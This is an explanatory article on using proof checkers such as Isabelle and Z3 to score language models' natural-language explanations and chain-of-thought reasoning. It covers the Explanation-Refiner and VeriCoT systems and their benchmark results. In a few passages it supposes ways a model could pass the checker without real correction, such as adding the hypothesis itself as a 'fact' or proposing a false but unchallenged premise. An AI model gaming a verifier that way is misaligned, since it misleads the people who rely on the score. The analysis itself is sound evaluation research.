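# Using proof checkers to score language models' reasoning and self-correction

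## Explanations, valid arguments and proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that takes a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows the rules of its logic. Mathematicians use proof checkers to check theorems, and engineers use them to check hardware and software. In the 2020s, researchers also began using them to score the reasoning of language models. A language model can give a right answer and a bad reason for it, and until recently the only dependable way to catch this was for a person to read the reason. A proof checker can now test the reason instead, provided that a person or another program first translates the model's sentences into formulas.

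### Natural language inference

Much of this work grew out of natural language inference, a task in which a system receives two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they are related. The correct label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if neither holds.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built one of the main datasets for the task, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), with about 570,000 sentence pairs. They showed crowdworkers a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and asked them to write one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their example of a definitely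 true caption was "There are animals outdoors."

"Follows" has a looser sense here than in logic. Bowman and colleagues told workers to use the caption together with what they knew about the world, and getting from dogs to animals or from a field to the outdoors takes at least a little of that knowledge. Some pairs also depend on unstated assumptions. In the paper's example, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. Tying both sentences to a single photo removed most of this ambiguity, but labellers still disagreed on some pairs. When the researchers collected five labels each for about 57,000 pairs, at least three of the five agreed on 98% of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. An "entailment" in such a dataset is therefore a judgement that most readers share, not necessarily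 a theorem.

An explanation, in this field, is a set of sentences that a person or a model offers to show why the hypothesis follows. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, state exactly when an explanation succeeds as logic. Take a premise p, a hypothesis h and an explanation E made up of facts f₁, f₂, …, fₙ. The explanation is valid if and only if

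p ∪ E ⊨ h

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the right-hand side is true in every possible situation where everything on the left is true. In one example, the premise is "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background", the hypothesis is "A woman is playing an instrument", and the explanation is "A violin is an instrument." The premise alone does not strictly entail the hypothesis, because it contains nothing about instruments, but the premise and explanation together do.

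The condition covers entailment pairs. For a contradiction, the natural counterpart is that the premise and explanation together entail that the hypothesis is false. Neutral pairs fit less well. In one, the premise is that a woman is standing behind a child in a swing, and the hypothesis is that they are mother and daughter. The human-written explanation is that a child need not be a daughter, nor a woman a mother. This is sensible, but it explains why the hypothesis doesn't follow, so there is no deduction for a checker to check.

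### Valid, true, and the model's real reason

People who call an explanation "good" may mean at least three different things, and a proof checker bears directly on only one of them.

The relevant property is validity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a deductive argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have false premises. If the explanation in the violin example were "Every violin is a vegetable" and the hypothesis were "A woman is playing a vegetable," the argument would be valid even though the explanation is false.

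A valid argument can have false premises, so philosophers call an argument sound only when it is valid and its premises are all true. An argument with true premises can also be invalid. For example, "A violin has four strings" is true of ordinary violins, but it is an invalid explanation of why the woman is playing an instrument because it doesn't connect violins or strings with instruments.

An explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model might pick its answer from a superficial cue and then compose a plausible justification. This can happen in natural language inference because the SNLI dataset contains such cues. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping", for example, appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, trained one network to predict labels from the hypothesis alone, and it got 66 of the first 100 test labels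 right. A similar network trained to write explanations from the hypothesis alone got only about 7 of 100 correct. Explanations are evidently much harder than labels to get right from superficial cues, which is a fair reason to score them.

The same researchers compared two ways of adding explanations to a system. In one, a classifier chose the label and a second component then wrote an explanation for it, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice. In the other, the system wrote the explanation first, and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. The second design was slightly less accurate on labels (about 82% against 84%), but its labels at least depended on the explanations. These were small networks from 2018, but the distinction between the two designs is still relevant.

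A proof checker cannot show whether a model relied on a sentence or made it up afterwards, because the checker receives only formulas, and the sentence yields the same formulas in either case. Researchers often call an explanation "faithful" when it reflects the model's decision, as in the subtitle of *NILE* (2020), a system for natural language inference. A second sense of the word matters more for proof checkers, in which a formalisation is faithful if the formula means the same as the sentence it translates.

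### Lean, Isabelle and Z3

Three programs recur throughout this literature, and they do different jobs.

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs for the machine to check. A small program called the kernel does the checking. A user or a language model can write a proof by any means, but the kernel accepts it only if the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (statements assumed without proof) in the file and its imports. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but "not whether it is the intended statement". The manual also describes a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Three axioms are standard. If the list includes any that the author added, the theorem holds only relative to those additions. This is the case for most natural-language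 explanations. For example, "A violin is an instrument" is entered in the formal file as an axiom, and Lean accepts it without proof.

Isabelle is also a proof assistant, and its most common version, Isabelle/HOL, comes with a large library of mathematics. Its most useful feature for scoring explanations is that it can easily search for proofs as well as check them. *Hammering Away* (Blanchette, 2025) describes Sledgehammer, the tool that does much of this searching. Sledgehammer sends the statement to be proved, along with a selection of facts that can number in the hundreds, to several outside theorem provers at once, with a default time limit of 30 seconds. Unlike checkers, these provers look for proofs by themselves. When a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer typically produces a short proof text that Isabelle can run without outside help, and Isabelle's kernel checks the inferences. A bug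 in an outside prover therefore tends to waste time rather than let a false theorem through.

One of those outside provers is Z3, a free SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver from Microsoft Research. It takes a set of formulas, which may involve arithmetic as well as logic, and tries to determine whether they can all be true together. *Basic Commands*, a page of a guide to Z3, lists three possible answers. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that some situation makes all the formulas true, and Z3 can then describe one, which logicians call a model of the formulas. "Unsat" means that no situation makes them all true. "Unknown" means that Z3 could not determine whether such a situation exists.

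### Checking an argument by refutation

Z3 checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Scoring an explanation requires checking whether its conclusion follows from its premises. A standard way to do this with Z3 is to add the negation of the conclusion to the premises. If these cannot all be true together, then the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false, so the conclusion follows.

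Microsoft's *socrates.py*, a short example program for Z3, does this with the best-known argument in logic:

1. All humans are mortal: ∀x (Human(x) → Mortal(x))
2. Socrates is a human: Human(socrates)
3. So Socrates is mortal: Mortal(socrates)

The program first gives Z3 the two premises alone, and Z3 returns "sat". It then adds the negated conclusion, ¬Mortal(socrates), and Z3 returns "unsat". With Socrates in place of x, line 1 means that if Socrates is human, he is mortal. Line 2 makes him human, so he is mortal, which contradicts the added formula. The three formulas therefore can't all be true together, so no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, which is the definition of a valid argument.

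Without line 2, the same test returns "sat", and Z3 can describe a situation in which Socrates is neither human nor mortal. Such a counterexample is more informative than a bare rejection because it points to what the argument lacks.

The preliminary test of the premises alone checks whether they contradict each other. Contradictory premises can never all be true, so the answer would be "unsat" whatever conclusion one negated. For example, from "all humans are mortal", "Socrates is a human" and "Socrates is not mortal", one can validly derive that the moon is made of cheese.

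The violin example works the same way, with slightly longer formulas. Quan and colleagues treat an action as a thing in its own right, an event e, with an agent who performs it and a patient that undergoes it. Leaving out the smile and the background, the premise becomes

Woman(x) ∧ Violin(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y)

The explanation becomes ∀z (Violin(z) → Instrument(z)). The negated hypothesis is that no woman is the agent of any playing event whose patient is an instrument. The premise, the explanation and the negated hypothesis cannot all be true, so the explanation is valid. Without the explanation, the premise and the negated hypothesis can both be true, because the solver can construct a world where this violin is not an instrument. The solver treats "Violin" and "Instrument" as labels with no more content than "P" and "Q", so the argument fails unless the formulas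 state all the knowledge that SNLI's crowdworkers took for granted when reading the captions.

Testing everyday inferences by searching for a counterexample predates today's language models. *LangPro* (Abzianidze, 2017) describes a theorem prover for natural language that searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the hypothesis is false. If it finds none, it concludes that the premises entail the hypothesis. LangPro got its logical forms from a grammatical parser and 13 hand-written correction rules, and its general knowledge from WordNet, a dictionary of relations between words. Fewer than 3% of its entailment and contradiction judgements were wrong, but its overall accuracy on a standard test set was 82.1%, at the lower end of the 81–87% that leading systems of the time achieved. Language models have since offered a much more flexible way to translate sentences into formulas.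 Explanation-Refiner, a system by Quan and colleagues, uses a language model for this translation and Isabelle to check the reasoning.

### Word overlap and human judges

Before researchers turned to provers, they mostly scored explanations by comparing them with ones people had written. Camburu and colleagues collected such explanations by having crowdworkers explain the labels in SNLI. The resulting dataset, e-SNLI, has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

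The simple way to make the comparison is to count shared words. The usual measure, BLEU, comes from machine translation and reflects how many short runs of words in a text also occur in one or more reference texts. This suits logic badly. For example, "A violin is not an instrument" contradicts "A violin is an instrument" but contains all its words, while the paraphrase "Violins belong to the family of musical instruments" contains almost none of them.

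Camburu and colleagues concluded from their own data that BLEU was not reliable for scoring explanations. Their model's explanations scored 22.40 against two human references, about the same as a third human explanation, which scored 22.51 against the same two. But when the researchers read the model's explanations for the first 100 test pairs, about 35% were correct among the pairs the model had labelled correctly. They relied on reading the explanations from then on.

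According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that used e-SNLI for evaluation drew 50 to 100 human explanations at random and compared them by hand with their systems' explanations. Samples this small give only rough estimates. If half of a model's explanations are correct, a random sample of 100 will often give a figure anywhere between 40% and 60%, so a small difference between two systems may be due to chance. Researchers also have to repeat the comparison for every new model.

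Both methods assume that the human explanations are good. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?* They took 100 human explanations from each of three datasets: e-SNLI, where an explanation is usually a single sentence, and two collections of multiple-choice questions, QASC and WorldTree, where it may have two sentences or as many as sixteen. A question with its correct answer can serve as a hypothesis, so the same validity condition applies to all three. They checked whether each explanation entailed what it was supposed to explain, and sorted the 300 into five classes, which distinguished arguments that only lacked a premise from arguments with a clear logical error. A majority of the explanations were invalid, although they looked coherent.

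This is less serious than it sounds, at least in some cases. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man leaning over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck." The crowdworker's explanation is that leaning over the pickup implies touching it. Strictly, the argument also needs the fact that a pickup truck is a truck, but any human reader would supply that, and stating it would seem pedantic. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 of these explanations by a more forgiving standard, whether the writer had mentioned the required points. They found an error rate of just under 10% overall and about 20% for entailment pairs. The stricter standard therefore probably explains a good part of the gap between the two studies, and careless crowdworkers explain less of it than the headline result suggests.

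Still, the audit reveals a problem with the older scoring methods. A model that imitated its human references perfectly would get the top score for word overlap, even though most of its arguments would be invalid. A proof checker avoids this problem because it needs no reference explanation and tests the model's explanation directly against the premise and the hypothesis.

### What has to hold for a verdict to count

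Judging a model's reasoning by a proof checker's verdicts depends on four premises, none of which is a matter of logic alone. These premises underlie three conclusions that people readily draw: that an accepted explanation shows good reasoning, that a rejected explanation is bad, and that a model which turns a rejection into an acceptance has corrected its mistake.

1. The translation is faithful. The checker judges formulas, and its verdict carries over to the model's sentences only if the formulas mean what the sentences mean.
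2. Acceptance means that the argument is good. "Every violin is a vegetable" passes as easily as "A violin is an instrument", and premises that contradict each other support any conclusion whatever.
3. Rejection means that the argument is bad. The explanation about the pickup truck would fail for want of a fact that every reader supplies, and a prover can also run out of time on an argument that is perfectly valid.
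4. A repair that passes is a correction. A model that learns of a rejection can fix the faulty step, but it can also add the hypothesis itself to the explanation as a new "fact", after which the proof is one line long.

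## Scoring a whole explanation with a theorem prover

Explanation-Refiner takes a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation in ordinary English and tests whether the hypothesis follows logically from the premise and the explanation together. A language model translates the sentences into Isabelle's formal language and drafts a proof, which Isabelle checks. If the proof fails, the model receives the step that failed, rewrites the explanation and tries again. Quan and colleagues presented the system in November 2024 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, where their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award.

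### Why actions become events

The translation has to record who did what. The obvious method, treating a verb as a relation between its subject and its object, needs a different relation when the sentence adds a detail such as a location. "A woman plays a violin" becomes Plays(x, y), where x is the woman and y the violin, but "a woman plays a violin in a park" needs a third place for the park, Plays(x, y, z). A prover treats the two versions of Plays as unrelated, so somebody would have to add a rule that whoever plays a violin in a park plays a violin, and similar rules for playing at night, playing for money and so on.

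The event-based formulas in the violin example avoid this problem. They break the sentence into small claims joined by "and": e is a playing, x is its agent, y is its patient, and e happens in z. If all the claims are true together, any subset of them is also true, so the prover can drop the claim about the park without a special rule. Linguists call this style neo-Davidsonian event semantics, after the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in the 1960s proposed treating actions as events.

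Quan and colleagues chose event-based formulas mainly because language models tend to lose information when they translate long sentences into logic, and these formulas stay fairly close to the original wording. The formulas can also relate one action to another. For example, "A wolf eating a sheep is an example of a predator hunting prey" contains two events, an eating e₁ and a hunting e₂, and its translation links them with example(e₁, e₂). Sentences without an action verb need no events, so "Gravity is a kind of force" becomes ∀x (Gravity(x) → Force(x)).

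Events suit photo captions, but some arguments need a different logic. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) gives the example of a patient who refuses life-saving treatment while not mentally competent. Respect for autonomy is normally a reason not to treat, but this refusal is not an autonomous decision, so the reason no longer applies. Ordinary first-order logic cannot directly express a reason that holds until something undercuts it, so the paper extends a successor of Explanation-Refiner to other logics.

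### The loop, step by step

The same language model usually does all the writing and translating, in response to a series of prompts with worked examples. Isabelle reads the result and checks it. One pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. The model picks out the action verbs and translates each sentence into a logical formula, then into Isabelle code. Each fact in the explanation becomes an axiom, which Isabelle accepts without proof. The premise and the hypothesis together become a theorem, with the premise as its assumption and the hypothesis as its conclusion.
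2. Isabelle reports any syntax errors, and the model tries to fix them, for up to three rounds. Many are type errors. In an example from the prompts, the code declares "At" as a relation between an event and a thing, but then uses it for a couple at a club, which is a relation between two things.
3. The model writes a rough argument in English for how the facts lead to the hypothesis, and notes which facts it does not need.
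4. The model turns the rough argument into a formal proof. Each step has the form "show X using Y by Z", where Y is a list of facts and Z is a tactic, a procedure that searches for a proof of that one step. The usual tactic is called "blast". The prompt forbids the command "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a step without any proof.
5. Isabelle checks the proof. If every step succeeds, the explanation counts as valid and the loop ends.
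6. If a step fails, the system takes the first error and finds the step and the facts behind it. It also drops facts that the proof does not need. The model then receives the failed step, the error message, its own rough argument and the relevant facts, and it rewrites the explanation. The next pass starts again from the translation.

The system tries to prove p ∧ B → h, where p is the premise, h is the hypothesis and B stands for the axioms the proof uses. It allows ten rewrites of an explanation, so Isabelle can test up to eleven versions. Isabelle gets stuck on some steps, so the system stops it after 65 seconds and treats the attempt as a failure.

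This design can reject a valid explanation. Isabelle checks the proof that the model drafted, and "blast" can search for a way to complete a single step but not for a different plan. A valid explanation therefore fails if the model plans the proof badly. Syntax errors can have the same effect. If any remain after three rounds of fixing, the published algorithm continues anyway, the check fails, and the model rewrites an explanation that may have been valid.

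### The violin example, with and without its explanation

The violin example from the previous section is short enough to follow all the way through. Its explanation, "A violin is an instrument", becomes the axiom

∀x (Violin(x) → Instrument(x))

The theorem assumes the premise. Its formula is the one given earlier, with four added claims for the smile and the background:

Smiling(x) ∧ Background(z) ∧ Turquoise(z) ∧ InFrontOf(x, z)

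The theorem then has to show the hypothesis, which is that there are an x, a y and an e with

Woman(x) ∧ Instrument(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y)

The proof that Quan and colleagues print has three steps:

1. From the premise, derive Woman(x) ∧ Violin(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y). This just drops the smile and the background.
2. Using the axiom, derive Woman(x) ∧ Instrument(y) ∧ Playing(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y). The axiom covers everything that is a violin, y is a violin, and so y is an instrument.
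3. Conclude that there are a woman, an instrument and a playing related in this way. The particular x, y and e from step 2 are the example that proves it.

Suppose someone deletes "A violin is an instrument" and the model drafts the same proof without it. Step 1 still works because it never used the axiom. Step 2 fails because "blast" has to derive Instrument(y), but "Instrument" does not occur in any of the formulas it can use. Step 3 would work if step 2 did, but the proof has already failed.

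The model would then receive the failed line, which in the system's format looks like this:

Proof failed at: then have "Woman x ∧ Instrument y ∧ Playing e ∧ Agent e x ∧ Patient e y" by blast

Isabelle's message narrows the search for the missing fact considerably. The failed line differs from the line before it only in having "Instrument" in place of "Violin", so the explanation needs a sentence saying that violins are instruments. Isabelle can't supply that sentence because it has no information about violins beyond the axioms, but the language model learned the fact in training and can restore it. If the message said only "invalid", the model would have to guess which part of the argument was at fault.

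Isabelle would also accept a proof repaired with "Anything that anyone plays is an instrument", which is false because people also play chess and football. Such false repairs seem to have been uncommon, since the human readers who checked the GPT models' repaired explanations found few factual errors.

### A repair that takes three versions

Most repairs require adding more than one missing sentence, and the models took about five rounds on average. In one e-SNLI item, the premise is that a woman peruses a photo album, and the hypothesis is "There is a lady with a book." The original explanation was "The lady is looking through a photo album which is a type of book."

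The proof failed, although most people would accept this explanation. The model then split the explanation into two general facts, that a woman can be called a lady and that a photo album is a type of book. This version also failed, because nothing connected perusing an album, in the premise, to being *with* a book, in the hypothesis. Isabelle accepted the third version, which kept both facts and added that if a woman is perusing a photo album, she is with a book.

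The final version is more complete than the original, and a reader could check each fact separately. But like the missing fact about the pickup truck, the added information is something any reader would supply. In the results, this item counts as an invalid explanation that became valid, just as if the original had contained a serious mistake. The percentages below therefore measure how often the system made explanations logically complete, not how often the originals were bad in the everyday sense.

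### Data and results

Quan and colleagues tested the system on 300 items, 100 each from e-SNLI, QASC and WorldTree, sampled to cover a wide range of sentence structures and meanings. Explanations are shortest in e-SNLI and longest in WorldTree. For the multiple-choice questions in QASC and WorldTree, they used any background in the question as the premise. The initial explanations came from the datasets, where people had written or assembled them.

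The five models dated from 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 did best. The share of its explanations that Isabelle accepted rose from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree.

The low initial scores are consistent with an earlier audit by Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas, which found most human explanations invalid. However, the scores don't reflect the quality of the datasets alone, because a faulty translation or a badly planned proof also lowers them. Quan and colleagues found that low initial scores often came from syntax errors.

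Every model improved with feedback, but some improved very little. GPT-3.5 came closest to GPT-4, ending with 44% on QASC and 29% on WorldTree. Llama2-70b repaired 7% of the explanations on e-SNLI, the easiest of the three datasets. On WorldTree, it repaired 3%, while Mixtral-8x7b and Mistral-small repaired 5% each.

All five models did worse on datasets with longer explanations. This is unsurprising, because the model has to translate every sentence that the proof needs, and one bad translation can break the proof. If a model translates each sentence adequately 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will translate a whole ten-sentence explanation adequately only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Longer explanations also need longer proofs, with more steps that can fail. But the datasets also differ in subject. WorldTree is about school science and e-SNLI is about photo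 captions, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop is due to length.

The syntax-fixing stage worked fairly well. In the best case on each dataset, the average number of theories with syntax errors (a "theory" is Isabelle's name for a file of axioms and theorems) fell as follows:

| Dataset | Before fixing | After up to three rounds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 7.82 | 2.45 | 69% |
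| QASC | 20.27 | 7.64 | 62% |
| WorldTree | 22.91 | 10.27 | 55% |

Llama2-70b and Mixtral-8x7b still produced faulty code after this stage, mainly on explanations with several complicated sentences. Isabelle can parse a theory that has no syntax errors, but the formulas may still mean something different from the English.

### Runs with later models

The same group ran Explanation-Refiner again a year later with four newer models. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) used it as the baseline for a redesigned system, Faithful-Refiner, with which the best model reached 95%, 90% and 73% on the three datasets. The table shows the percentage of explanations that Isabelle accepted before and after refinement with Explanation-Refiner.

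| Model | Year of paper | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 36 → 84 | 12 → 55 | 2 → 37 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 31 → 71 | 4 → 26 | 2 → 13 |
| Deepseek-V3 | 2025 | 25 → 69 | 4 → 38 | 3 → 31 |
| Llama3.1-70b | 2025 | 23 → 51 | 4 → 18 | 2 → 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2025 | 13 → 30 | 3 → 20 | 0 → 4 |

Oddly, GPT-4o did 29 percentage points worse on QASC than the older GPT-4. I would not conclude much about the two models from this, since the figures come from separate experiments.

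They do suggest that a score depends on the whole setup, including the prompts and the prover's settings, and not on the model alone. With 100 items per dataset, small gaps could also easily be chance, such as the one between GPT-4o's 71% and Deepseek-V3's 69% on e-SNLI.

The loop also requires many calls to the language model. In the 2025 runs, a successful repair took 28 to 35 calls on e-SNLI and 39 to 52 on WorldTree, depending on the model.

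As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the complete loop with a 2026 model. The closest experiment, from September and October 2026, covers only the translation. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash formalised the 100 e-SNLI items from the 2025 study and revised its translations up to five times. Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the results, and a language model rated about 63% of them faithful to the English. The proofs were placeholders, so Isabelle checked only that it could read each theory, not whether the explanation was valid. These results suggest that syntax errors, which held back the models of 2023, are now a much smaller obstacle, at least for short explanations.

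*Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method in agents that play a word game in which the players try to identify a spy. Isabelle helps an agent check whether the other players' descriptions fit its own secret word. The agents ran on older models, GPT-4o and three others from roughly the same period, so we can infer little from the results about how current models would score on explanations.

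### Three scores from one loop

Quan and colleagues intended the system to jointly evaluate explaining, formalising and correcting errors. The loop produces a separate count for each. The number of theories with syntax errors measures formalising. If the model wrote the explanations, the share that pass the first check measures explaining. The share of rejected explanations that pass after rewriting measures correcting.

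The share of rejected explanations that a model repairs can be calculated from the published figures. When GPT-4 ran the loop on e-SNLI, Isabelle initially rejected 64 of the 100 explanations, and GPT-4 turned 48 of those (75%) into accepted ones. It repaired 43 of 88 on QASC (49%) and 35 of 98 on WorldTree (36%). These figures don't show whether the repairs are real corrections, but anyone can compute them for a new model without collecting new human judgements, so Explanation-Refiner is a benchmark as well as a tool for cleaning up datasets.

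The published experiments started from explanations that people had written, so their scores don't purely measure how well a model explains. In the 2025 runs, 31% of the e-SNLI explanations passed the first check with GPT-4o, but only 13% passed with GPT-4o-mini. Both models started from the same sentences, so the difference must come from how they translated them and drafted the proofs. A test of a model's own explanations would have the model write the first version too, and would preferably use the same translator for every model.

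One of the paper's examples shows how the three abilities get mixed up. The premise describes a male bartender dressed all in black, and the hypothesis is "A person in black." The human explanation was "A bartender, who is a person, is wearing black." The model translated this as a claim that *some* bartender is a person and is black (its way of writing "in black"). It then tried to prove that the particular bartender in the premise is such a person, which does not follow, and the system marked the explanation invalid. But the model had translated the hypothesis as claiming only that some person is black, which follows directly from the explanation, so the theorem was provable and the error was in the model's drafted proof.

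The second version failed for a different reason. It included the fact that a person wearing black is in black, but the model had translated the premise with the predicate "Dress" and the new fact with "Wearing", and no axiom connected them. The third version used "dressed in black" throughout and passed. The results therefore show an invalid explanation that the model corrected in two rounds, although the failures came from a badly planned proof and a mismatch between two translations. Quan and colleagues partly separated the stages by having GPT-4 translate for the other models, all of which then repaired more explanations.

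## Checking a chain of reasoning step by step

Explanation-Refiner gives a single verdict on a whole explanation. Language models, however, usually write out their reasoning as a chain of thought, a series of steps that ends in an answer, and a chain can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a claim for benefits. A child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. A model might reason that Charlie is at most 15, that he lives with a parent, and that he therefore qualifies. The answer is right, but the first step is wrong because Charlie turned 18 that year.

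This chain would probably pass if given to Explanation-Refiner as an explanation, because the system takes every sentence as an axiom and anyone who is at most 15 is also under 21. Treating sentences as axioms makes sense for general facts such as "A violin is an instrument". But most sentences in a chain of thought are conclusions the model has drawn from the question or from earlier steps, and a step-by-step checker tests whether each of them has any support.

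A right answer is especially weak evidence of good reasoning when a question has few possible answers. A model whose reasoning fails completely on a true-or-false question still has an even chance of being right. Feng and colleagues write that models often make logical errors but still reach right answers, though they do not measure how often.

### How VeriCoT tests a step

VeriCoT is the checker that Feng and colleagues built. A language model translates the steps into formulas and Z3 tests them. The system keeps a list of established statements, which is empty at the start, and takes the steps in order:

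1. **Translate the step.** The language model writes the step as a formula, using the names and properties that earlier steps introduced. If it lacks a word, it adds one to the vocabulary and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable" and moves on.
2. **Test for contradiction.** If the established statements rule the step out, VeriCoT marks it as a "contradiction", leaves it off the list and moves on.
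3. **Test for entailment.** If the established statements already imply the step, it passes and joins the list.
4. **Look for a premise.** Otherwise, the language model proposes premises that would support the step, taken from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them and discards any that conflict with the list. If the remaining premises and the list together imply the step, it passes, and the premises join the list along with it. If not, VeriCoT marks the step "ungrounded".

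As in the Socrates example, Z3 tests whether formulas can all be true together. It tests the list with the new step to check for contradiction, and the list with the step's negation to check for entailment. If Z3 returns "sat" both times, the list neither contradicts nor entails the step, and VeriCoT needs a premise. A chain counts as valid only if every step passes.

The shared vocabulary helps prevent mismatched translations like the one in the bartender example. VeriCoT's model receives the words it has already used and must try those first.

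The published algorithm seems to add an ungrounded step to the list even though the step has failed. The chain is invalid either way, but later steps can then pass or fail on their own merits, so the errors mark the steps that went wrong rather than every step after them.

### Charlie's claim, with the right age and a wrong one

In the correct version of the chain, Charlie is at most 18. Its four steps go through VeriCoT as follows:

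1. "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob" becomes birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie). The list is empty, so nothing implies this or rules it out. The language model finds the same statement in the question, and the step passes.
2. "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The list contains a birth year but nothing about ages. The language model proposes a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year: ∀x, y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)). Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step follows.
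3. "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies" is not on the list either, but the source document has a stronger rule that covers everyone under 21. Anyone who is 18 or younger is under 21, so the step follows from that rule.
4. "Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023" follows from the first three steps without a new premise. If the model had written that Charlie does not qualify, VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction.

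Suppose the second step reads "Charlie is at most 15". Feng and colleagues say VeriCoT would report this as a contradiction of the premise about birth years, but by their own definitions it would not. The premise implies only that Charlie is at most 18. Both statements would be true if he were 14, so Z3 would find them consistent. To produce a contradiction, the list would also need a lower limit, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year, minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17.

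The wrong step therefore goes on to the search for premises, where the outcome depends on the language model. If the model finds no support for the claim, VeriCoT reasonably marks it ungrounded. But the model might propose "Charlie was at most 15 in 2023" as something the question implies. That premise is false, but it doesn't conflict with anything on the list, so Z3 doesn't reject it and the wrong step passes. Z3 can establish that a premise supports a step, but the language model has to judge whether the premise is true.

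### Three rejected chains with right answers

Feng and colleagues print one chain for each type of failure, and all three end in the right answer.

The ungrounded example comes from ProofWriter, a collection of small puzzles made of artificial facts and rules. In this puzzle, the mouse eats the tiger, and if something eats the tiger, then the tiger visits the mouse. From these and other statements, it follows that the mouse visits the rabbit. The model's chain reaches this conclusion correctly, but its second step adds in passing that "no other eating relationships exist". VeriCoT finds no support for this claim and rejects the chain. The claim is also false, because the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT does not report a contradiction because it compares claims only with the statements it has already collected, not with the whole source text, and no step had needed the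 sentence about the rabbit.

The contradiction comes from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with research abstracts as sources. The question is whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. According to one source sentence, such channels let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and VeriCoT's formula makes this a strict upper limit. The model then concludes that the channels let through large therapeutic molecules. A common-sense premise puts the weight of these molecules above 1,000 daltons, so the formulas contradict each other. But the source also describes one kind of connexin channel as permeable to large molecules, so the contradiction reflects a tension in the source as much as a mistake by the model.

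The untranslatable step comes from SARA, a set of questions about American tax law. Bob did agricultural labour for Alice, and the question is whether a section of the tax code about such labour applies. The model gives the right answer, but its reasoning includes a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications" because Alice is an American employer. VeriCoT's logic cannot express "might", so the whole chain fails. A model that never hedges would do better on this test, even though the remark was harmless and arguably careful.

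Across the three datasets, ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure.

### Pass rates and right answers

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They report the share of chains that passed (the pass rate) and the share of passed chains that had the right answer (the precision). Multiplying the two gives the share of all chains that passed and had the right answer, which they call the verified correct answer rate.

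| | ProofWriter (rule puzzles) | SARA (tax law) | BioASQ (biomedicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 367 | 340 |
| Pass rate | 45.2% | 15.2% | 25.3% |
| Right answers among passed chains | 94.1% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| Right answers among all chains | 75.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Passed and right | 42.5% | 13.2% | 21.3% |

These figures imply that on the rule puzzles, 94% of the chains that passed had the right answer, compared with about 61% of those rejected, so a pass is quite informative. In biomedicine, about 80% of the rejected chains were right, just four points below those that passed. Only about 86 chains passed, so this gap could easily be chance. The gap in tax law is about eight points, but it is based on only 56 passed chains.

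VeriCoT also rejects about 44% of the chains with right answers on ProofWriter, 74% on BioASQ and 83% on SARA. The rate is probably lowest on ProofWriter because its puzzles contain every fact and rule a solver needs, in short sentences that are easy to translate into formulas. The statutes in SARA and the research abstracts in BioASQ are much harder to translate, and arguments about them rely on background knowledge.

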